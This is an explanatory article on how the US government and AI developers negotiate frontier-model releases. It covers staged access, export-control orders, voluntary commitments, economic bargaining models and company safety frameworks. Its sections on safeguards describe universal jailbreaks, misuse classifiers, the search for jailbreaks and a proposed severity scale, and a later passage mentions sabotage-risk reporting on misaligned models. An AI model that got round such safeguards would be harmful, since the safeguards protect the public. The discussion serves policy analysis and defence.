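# How bargaining between governments and AI developers shapes which capabilities are released

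## What do governments and AI developers bargain over?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little help. A handful of companies build most of them, and the main US developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Governments care about these models because the same capability can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to an engineer who wants to repair it.

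No US federal law sets when a company may release a frontier model. Executives and officials negotiate the release date, who gets the model first, how much it should refuse to do, and which outside experts may test it beforehand. These negotiations are mostly private and often take place in the last weeks before a launch.

### From the laboratory to the public

A new model's first users are the developer's own staff, who write code and run research with it before anyone outside the company sees it. Outsiders hear little about this internal use, though it is becoming more important. In June 2026, Anthropic described AI doing an increasing share of the company's research tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Governments can also restrict internal use. The US government's restriction on two Anthropic models that month covered foreign nationals employed by the company, according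 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Governments and developers also bargain over which organisations, known as trusted partners, can use a model before the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, and offered it to members of Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The company later extended access to about 150 more organisations. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 with about 20 companies, all approved by the US government. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

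Developers also sell access through an interface, usually called an API. The customer's software sends a request to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's servers and gets an answer. The customer never holds the model, so the developer can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. General release opens the model to anyone who signs up, often through an app such as ChatGPT. OpenAI took GPT-5.6 from its small preview to general release in 13 days, based on the 9 July launch date in *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on the company's community forum.

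Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make it work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes models this way. Anthropic could switch off its two models in June because customers reached them over a connection that the company could cut. Nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded, so a government that wants a say over open weights has to get it before the developer publishes them.

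In a staged release, a developer makes a model available first to a few users and later to more. Officials can accept one stage and object to the next, and they can ask for a different level of protection at each stage.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for only a small group of Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind.

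A government can accept weaker safeguards on a model when fewer people have access to it. When the government relaxed its June restrictions, it first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June. Four days later, it lifted the controls on Fable 5, the version for the general public, which has stronger safeguards. The government apparently accepted Mythos 5's weaker safeguards because its users were few and known.

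OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the launch post for the strongest GPT-5.6 model, describes the company's layers of safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. Classifiers, automated systems that look for signs of misuse, check the output as the model produces it. If they detect a likely violation in a higher-risk case, the answer can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security researcher who asks similar questions.

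Governments and developers can also bargain over how strict a model's safeguards should be. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this the safety margin. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. During the June dispute, it also trained a new classifier against the specific technique that had worried the government. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic in effect secured the model's return partly by accepting this inconvenience to its customers.

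A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks only unlock behaviour in the safety margin, which is unlikely to hurt anyone. Others unlock one particular harmful behaviour. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful tasks. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Anthropic reported at the end of June that nobody had yet found one for Fable 5, but it thinks full immunity is probably impossible for any model.

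If every model has some jailbreaks, governments and developers need to agree on how severe a jailbreak must be to make a release unacceptable. As of mid-2026, the industry had no common scale for severity, so an official and a developer could study the same jailbreak and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model should stay on sale. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different offensive tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could get the technique.

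Much of what outsiders know about these matters comes from the system card, in which a developer reports a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards at launch. OpenAI published one with the GPT-5.6 preview and judged that the strongest model, Sol, stayed below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. Because OpenAI wrote the framework, set the threshold and judged the result, officials who want a second opinion need pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before release.

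### The official bodies

Six public bodies come up again and again in these negotiations.

- CAISI is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump, and by November 2026 had the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.
- UK AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models and their safeguards.
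- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.
- The US Commerce Department runs export controls, the rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries and to foreign nationals.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from within the White House. It made the GPT-5.6 request together with the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Quartz (2026).
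- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act.

Governments and developers can also bargain over which testers get access to new models, and one government may want access withheld from another. UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US systems were secure (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

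### What each side holds

A government's most obvious source of power is law. At the end of September 2026, Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that new federal AI law was a distant prospect in the United States because Trump opposed it and Congress was at an impasse. The government can use export controls without new legislation. The June order to Anthropic was the first known time the US had used them this way, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Export controls are a crude tool for this purpose. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

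The government is also a large customer. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep federal contracts coming. But officials who want to use a model also have a reason to stay on good terms with its maker. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that on 5 June Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to get the most advanced models to their staff.

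Officials can also keep what they know about threats classified, which makes their objections hard to answer. The letter Anthropic received in June gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had to work out for itself what had prompted it. Officials have kept rules secret too. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

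Public pressure also influences the bargaining. Trump met AI executives at the White House on 29 September in response to Americans' fears about the technology, and six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before. This suggests that public pressure got the companies to sign but perhaps didn't get them to commit to much that was new.

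The developer's main asset is its knowledge of the model. It has observed the training, has the test results, and employs the people who can interpret them. The government has far fewer such people. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). A company can therefore offer expertise. In the same post that announced the end of the export controls, Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to its models, technical staff to work beside them, and significant computing power.

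A company can also withhold this help. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Officials could still issue an order if a company refused, but they would know less about what they were restricting.

Finally, developers can argue that foreign rivals will not wait. Trump made this argument too in September, when he described AI as a race between the United States and China with no second place. The strength of the argument depends on what rivals can already do. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities that had alarmed the government in June, so restricting Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from others. But Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Holding back its release could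 delay others' access to abilities that rivals can't yet match, so the argument is weakest for the newest capabilities, which worry governments most.

### Five kinds of arrangement

Officials and executives use words like "voluntary" and "agreement" loosely. A better guide is what happens to a developer that refuses.

| Arrangement | What it is | What happens to a developer that refuses | Example |
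|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A public promise, usually by several companies | Bad publicity and perhaps official displeasure, but no legal penalty | The accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump called "morally binding" |
| Agreement | A signed arrangement between one company and one agency | No testing takes place under it, and the company loses a working relationship with the agency | CAISI's testing agreements |
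| Request | An official asks a company to do something about a particular release | No penalty for the refusal itself, but an order may follow | The limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| Order | A binding instruction to a particular company | The company breaks the law; wilful breaches of US export controls can bring prison sentences | The June 2026 directive to Anthropic |
| Statute | A law that applies to every developer of a given kind | Penalties that the legislature has set in advance, with a right to go to court | The EU AI Act, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

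Agreements can change without any change in the law. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

The line between a request and an order is the hardest to draw. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI called its limited launch voluntary. No law compelled it, but the launch came two weeks after the order to Anthropic, so OpenAI knew what the government was willing to do. OpenAI's public post mentioned only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", which sounds much more like a licence.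 Critics see this as de facto licensing, in which developers wait for official approval although no law requires it.

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump told government agencies to design a voluntary review of frontier models and specified that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Developers can decline to hand over a model, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that the NSA can label it a covered frontier model without their consent.

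### Chronology

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- 29 August 2024: CAISI, under its original name, announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 2 August 2025: The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
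- May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: The US government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspends both for all users.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the government's request.
- July 2026: Anthropic restores Fable 5 on the 1st, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 widely on the 9th.
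- 3 August 2026: The White House announces that it has finalised its voluntary testing framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI sign the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump.
- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reports that officials have asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office.

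## Why would a developer accept a limit that no law requires?

No law required OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at first, so it could have refused. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1990s, mostly in environmental policy, where governments often ask polluters for promises instead of passing laws. The usual explanation is that the firm expects something worse if it refuses. Glachant (2004) points out in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* that a firm may sign a costly agreement because it expects the alternative law to cost more.

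### Polluters and the threat of a law

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli set out the standard model in a 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, and in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the model, a regulator offers a firm an agreement to cut pollution. If the firm refuses, the legislature imposes a law with probability p. The firm therefore signs if the agreement costs it no more than p times what the law would cost it.

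Segerson and Miceli showed that when there is a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. The firm generally agrees to clean up more when a law is more likely. If a law is likely enough, the agreed cleanup can reach the level that is best for society, but it may not.

The probability p that a law will pass is often well below one, which is why many agreements are weaker than the laws they replace. Suppose a firm faces a 25% chance of a law that would cost it $100 million. Its expected cost is $25 million, so it won't promise to spend more than that. If cleanup costs the same either way, $25 million pays for less of it than the law would have required. The agreement can match the law only if the firm saves a lot by choosing its own methods, or if fighting the law would be expensive.

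Other economists are more pessimistic. Schmelzer (1997), in *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy*, finds that bargaining leaves pollution above the efficient level, whether one side makes a final offer or the two sides split the gains. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may use voluntary agreements as a weak substitute when political opposition makes a tax impossible. Lyon's argument fits the United States in 2026 fairly well, given the deadlock over new AI law.

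A firm that signs a voluntary agreement may not keep its promise. Most such agreements are not binding, so in Glachant's model the regulator can punish a broken promise only by seeking the law later. An impatient firm may sign without intending to comply, just to postpone the law. Glachant finds that a non-binding agreement never reaches the social optimum but can still do better than legislation in two situations. The first is when lobbying has little effect on legislators and the firm is patient, so the prospect of a strict law leads it to comply. The second is when lobbying has a large effect and the firm is impatient. The firm may well break its promise, but lobbying would have made the law too weak to do better.

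A firm may restrain itself to head off a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) note that organising for a new law takes consumers time and money. If a firm cuts its pollution enough, a law would bring consumers too little further benefit to justify the effort. The firm has no reason to go further, so it can stop well short of what a law would have required. The data support the basic idea, since firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when conservation groups gained members, which the three economists used as a measure of the threat of a law. The AI companies' accord of September 2026, which responded to public fear but added little new, may be a similar move.

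### Governing by threat

Lawmakers and agencies sometimes deliberately use threats as a substitute for rules. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, examined ten cases in which lawmakers threatened to pass a bill unless firms, professions or institutions changed their behaviour. Such a threat can be credible because lawmakers have committed themselves in advance, have a reputation for following through, or feel strongly enough to act even against their own interests. The negotiations that follow can also give lawmakers information that only the firms had.

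Halfteck still concludes that lawmakers should not govern by threat. A threat can get results without a majority vote, a chance for the president to veto, or review by a court. Halfteck argues that in the long run the damage to democratic and constitutional principles outweighs the gains, so the best domain for legislative threats is "an empty set".

*Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defends the use of threats by regulators, mainly when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, such as just after the invention of a new technology. Threats are much harder to justify in a mature industry. Frontier AI meets Wu's condition about as well as any industry could, but the defence gets weaker as officials learn enough to write a rule.

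Brito (2014) replied that this approach undermines the rule of law, since agencies often choose informal methods to avoid the review that formal rules go through. US courts generally review only an agency's final actions, so the target of a threat usually has nothing to challenge in court. The GPT-5.6 release illustrates the problem. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic got the go-ahead from the government before wide release, yet the White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. A company that objected to such a process would struggle to identify a decision to appeal.

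### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, with invented values for most of the quantities. An official asks a developer to delay a release by d days. If the developer refuses, the government issues an order with probability p. The order takes the model off the market for T days and does further lasting damage, such as lost customers, worth F days of revenue. If agreeing removes the risk of an order completely, the developer should accept any delay up to

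d = p(T + F).

Suppose p is 0.25, T is 18 days (about as long as Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June), and F is 30 days. The developer then accepts at most 0.25 × (18 + 30) = 12 days. If agreeing lowers the risk of an order from 0.25 to only 0.05, rather than to zero, it accepts at most 0.20 × 48 = 9.6 days.

An order can also hurt the government by provoking lawsuits, angering customers, and damaging relations with a company whose models it wants to use. A 2026 article in Just Security argued that the US government had come to depend on an AI company even though the two were openly in conflict. Suppose the government considers these harms as bad as losing 10 days of delay. An order gains it 18 days, so the net gain is 8. Since an order follows a refusal only a quarter of the time, a refusal is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 days to the government, and it should accept any offer of more than 2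 days.

Every delay between 2 and 12 days therefore leaves both sides better off than a refusal would. The theory so far doesn't determine where in that range they settle. If the government can make a final offer, it can get close to 12 days, and if the developer can, the delay may be barely more than 2. A common way to pick a point between these is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Here it gives an equal split, at 7 days.

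The width of the range is p(F + C), where C is the order's cost to the government. The length of the order cancels out because the government gains each day that the developer loses. F and C remain because each is a loss to one side that doesn't benefit the other. As long as both sides agree on p, there is always a deal that avoids these losses, as in Segerson and Miceli's model with one firm.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the range:

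| Change from the main example | Least the government accepts (days) | Most the developer accepts (days) | Equal split (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Agreement leaves a 0.05 risk of an order | 1.6 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| The threat is more credible: p rises to 0.5 | 4 | 24 | 14 |
| Customers are impatient: each day of delay costs 1.5 days of revenue | 2 | 9.5 | 5.75 |
| The government wants the model itself: an order costs it 14 days | 1 | 12 | 6.5 |

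Credibility matters most here, since doubling p doubles the agreed delay. Impatient customers make the developer less willing to wait, and holding back a model is expensive anyway. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers who expected labs to release models that could automate AI research most often cited the need for revenue and investment.

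A rival's release can eliminate the government's threat to suspend a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the choice between restricting a model and publishing it. Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get similar abilities elsewhere, so it may hold up defenders more than sophisticated attackers. Suppose that, in the example, a rival's model halves the value of each day of delay to the government. The government would then gain the equivalent of only 9 of the original days from an 18-day order, and would still lose the equivalent of 10 by issuing it. A government that weighs only this case wouldn't issue the order, and a developer that knows this can refuse. However, the rival also makes a suspension more damaging to the developer if it does come, because customers who lose access can switch.

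### Several developers

A developer may be willing to wait if its rivals do too, but afraid to wait alone. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which competition to develop advanced AI can lead firms to put speed first. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) likewise point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a lab that takes part in voluntary federal review ships later than one that doesn't.

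Free riding is worst when the threat is a law for the whole industry. Suppose a law would set each of two developers back 48 days, and a voluntary delay by either one would halve the law's probability from 0.25 to 0.125. The developer that delays gains 6 days in expectation, so it will offer a delay of at most 6 days. Its rival also gains 6 days, without delaying. Rivals can't free ride in this way when the threat is an order against a single company, so such an order can be a stronger threat than a law even when the two are equally likely and would set the company back equally.

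Free-riding doesn't always prevent an agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that when an industry faces a tax unless it meets a joint target, some firms have an incentive to take part even though others free-ride. Among AI developers, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as showing the beginnings of mutual policing but having a very long way to go.

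Some developers might therefore welcome a rule that binds everyone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, minimum safety standards leave both companies better off and the technology safer, because each can rely on the other to do its part. But a weak standard that applies only to the second company can lead the first to invest less in safety, making the product less safe than it would be with no regulation. The two companies are partners in a supply chain, so the result applies to rival labs only by analogy.

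*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race between AI developers and gives a more hopeful result for promises. Developers choose whether to join a binding agreement to act safely, and their peers or an institution sanction those that join and then break it. In a short race, this leads to good outcomes for society in every scenario the model covers. The result depends on the sanctions, but the September 2026 accord carries no legal penalty.

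### Repeated dealings

Governments and developers bargain again at the next release. According to Axios, Altman called OpenAI's talks with the government "our first time through it" and said there were things to learn for next time. A developer that expects more requests may refuse even one that is easy to meet if it thinks agreeing will invite larger demands. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, reportedly raised a similar concern in May 2026, that voluntary review could become de facto licensing.

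The developer also has to care enough about future punishment. Suppose it promises a 7-day delay, and breaking the promise would bring an expected loss of 12 days a year later. If the developer counts next year's losses at half their value, it treats the punishment as a loss of 6 days. That is less than the 7 days it would lose by waiting, so it breaks the promise. This is Glachant's problem of the impatient firm, and it may be severe in AI, where a few weeks' lead can seem worth more than good relations next year.

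A government that bargains repeatedly can benefit from carrying out a threat even if doing so leaves it worse off in the current case. Suppose an order gains the government 18 days but loses it 20, for a net loss of 2. If the order convinces the next developer that p is 0.5 instead of 0.25, the equal split in the main example rises from 7 days to 14, which more than makes up for the loss.

The June order probably had some effect of this kind. Before it, US officials had generally not treated foreign customers' remote use of American software as an export, so a developer could reasonably have doubted that export controls would apply to remote use of a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites reports that other major developers now let the government approve who may use their strongest models. The timing is consistent with the order having influenced them, but they may also have had other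 reasons, such as their own worries about misuse.

### Divided governments and empty threats

In practice, parts of the government disagree, although the example treats it as a single negotiator. On 21 May 2026, the White House called off the signing of an executive order on frontier models about three hours before the ceremony, after Sacks telephoned Trump. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, a faction that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the order signed. Axios also reported that the agencies negotiating with developers sometimes disagreed with one another.

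Such divisions make a promise from any one office less valuable. If a developer agrees to a delay but another agency may still object, the risk of an order might fall only from 0.25 to 0.15. The longest delay the developer would accept then drops from 12 days to 4.8. A friendly office can also give a company a deal that is bad for the public. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, could not rule out agreements that reduce social welfare. In one version of Hansen's model, as Glachant describes it, a politically biased regulator makes a deal with the polluter that a legislature acting in the public interest would not have chosen.

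Disagreement within the government also makes p hard to estimate, which can cause bargaining to fail. In the main example, the government won't accept less than 2 days. If the developer thinks the chance of an order is only 3%, it will offer at most 0.03 × 48 = 1.44 days, so the two sides can't reach a deal, even though both would lose from an order. No deal is possible whenever the developer's estimate of p is less than a sixth of the government's. Orders can therefore happen because a developer mistakes a real threat for a bluff, which is more likely if the government bluffs too often.

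### Reasons to wait without a threat

A developer may also want to delay a release for its own reasons. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a lab that decides when to give a new model to defenders and when to give it to everyone, including attackers. Defenders must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit and can sometimes build one by studying the repair. Giving the model to defenders first therefore helps them, while releasing it to both sides at once doesn't and can hurt them. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public could use the model.

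The lab in this model weighs the benefit to defenders against the drawbacks of delay, and its best choice is to give defenders early access for a period. This result assumes that the lab cares about defenders' welfare, and it relies on estimates of AI capability that a panel of language models supplied. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies a bank that uses an AI model to search its software for flaws before an attacker gets the same tool. The best policy can be to withhold the AI model, stage its release or release it at once. The case for a short head start is stronger when wide access is more valuable.

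Neither model includes a government that threatens a developer and bargains with it, and no published study seems to have estimated p or F for an AI company. Running the formula backwards gives a rough guide. If OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 cost it 13 full days of revenue, and T + F was 48 days, then agreeing made sense if OpenAI put the chance of an order at 27% or more. But some customers had access during the preview, so it probably cost less than that, and outsiders can only guess at F.

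The developer's own motives make such estimates even harder. If a developer would have given defenders a 5-day head start anyway, the government obtained only 2 days of a 7-day delay. Anthropic, for example, restricted Mythos Preview two months before the June order.

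## Did the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 change releases?

In July 2023, AI companies promised the White House to test new models and publish the results. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, they promised the British and South Korean governments to hold back models that were too dangerous. Developers have since published many more safety documents, but there is little evidence that the promises delayed or stopped a release.

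### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Two of the eight commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) directly concern releases. The companies agreed to "internal and external red-teaming", in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, for all major releases within the commitments' scope. They also agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" within that scope. The reports were to include the safety tests the companies had run.

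Neither promise obliged a company to act on a bad result, so a developer could find a danger, report it and release the model anyway. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any already on the market. The Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

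The Seoul promises went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai, and the total later rose to 20. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme, they would "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't bring the risk below the threshold. But each company chose its own thresholds. The companies also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, and to explain publicly any change in their approach.

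Companies faced no legal penalty for breaking either set of promises. But the White House described its commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations replaced them, much as in Segerson and Miceli's model.

### How well did companies keep the White House promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough answer in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every item, agreed on about 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

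The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, although many got full marks only because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do make them still averaged 84%.

The weakest area was the security of model weights (a model's trained parameters), where eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores it describes.

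These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets a zero. The scores also can't show whether any release changed, because no indicator covers withholding a model, which the companies never promised the White House they would do. The closest indicators concern testing, and the results there were poor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the risks on the White House's list. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

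### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as better than rival models by "meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics soon called this a breach of the promises Google had made in Washington and Seoul. According to TIME, Google published a short model card (its name for a system card) 22 days after the release, and gave details of specific safety tests only on 28 April.

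In August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to publish safety reports on a set timeline and to name each model's outside testers.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. But it admitted to TIME that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release. In April, a Google executive had said that the release was "experimental", that the company had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card at the full launch. Yet Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

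Google has a reasonable case that it kept to the wording of its promises. It had agreed to publish reports, but not by launch day, and it had not promised that a government would test each model before release. The "experimental" label is a weaker excuse, since a model that anyone can use is a public release. Even if a late report keeps the promise, outsiders who read it a month after launch cannot influence the decision to release.

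Other developers also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool it launched in February 2025, 22 days after the release. xAI had published none for Grok 4 by the end of August, more than a month after launch. A company that decides for itself which models count as frontier models can also decide when its promises apply. Nolan reported that OpenAI declined to write a report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

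### From promises to company frameworks

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the Seoul promises drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. These three developers therefore promised to produce something they already had. Anthropic had published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

The summit may have had more effect on other companies. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, over half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The timing fits the February 2025 deadline, though the EU's duties for developers also began in August 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still published nothing.

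A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and commits the company to test for them. If a model comes close to a threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards and security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising when the criteria come from such mature industries, but a company that followed the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

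The low marks matter most for the Seoul promise not to deploy a model above a threshold. The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed one. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also kept discretion over whether to pause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the arrangement because each company defines safety, tests its own model and interprets the result.

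### Has a framework held back a model?

The clearest documented effect of a framework is on a model's safeguards rather than its release date. Anthropic's policy calls for protections known as ASL-3, including classifiers, access controls and tighter security, once a model reaches the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic has put these protections in place, and that Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, has stressed how much effort they took. Anthropic would plausibly have done less without a written requirement. However, the company narrowed the requirement in May 2025, when it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders.

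Frameworks have also influenced the timing of tests. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline and had omitted some basic techniques from other evaluations. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of concerns about hacking, but its framework apparently did not require this, since Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from it in February. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 isn't an example of the commitments changing a release either, since officials had asked for it.

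A framework can even discourage a company from admitting that a model is dangerous. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but said this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, a new version of Anthropic's framework dropped that threshold, kept only a higher one, and no longer promised the detailed case. Anthropic itself argued that the old version had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, as Williams and Freund explain.

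### Loosening the frameworks

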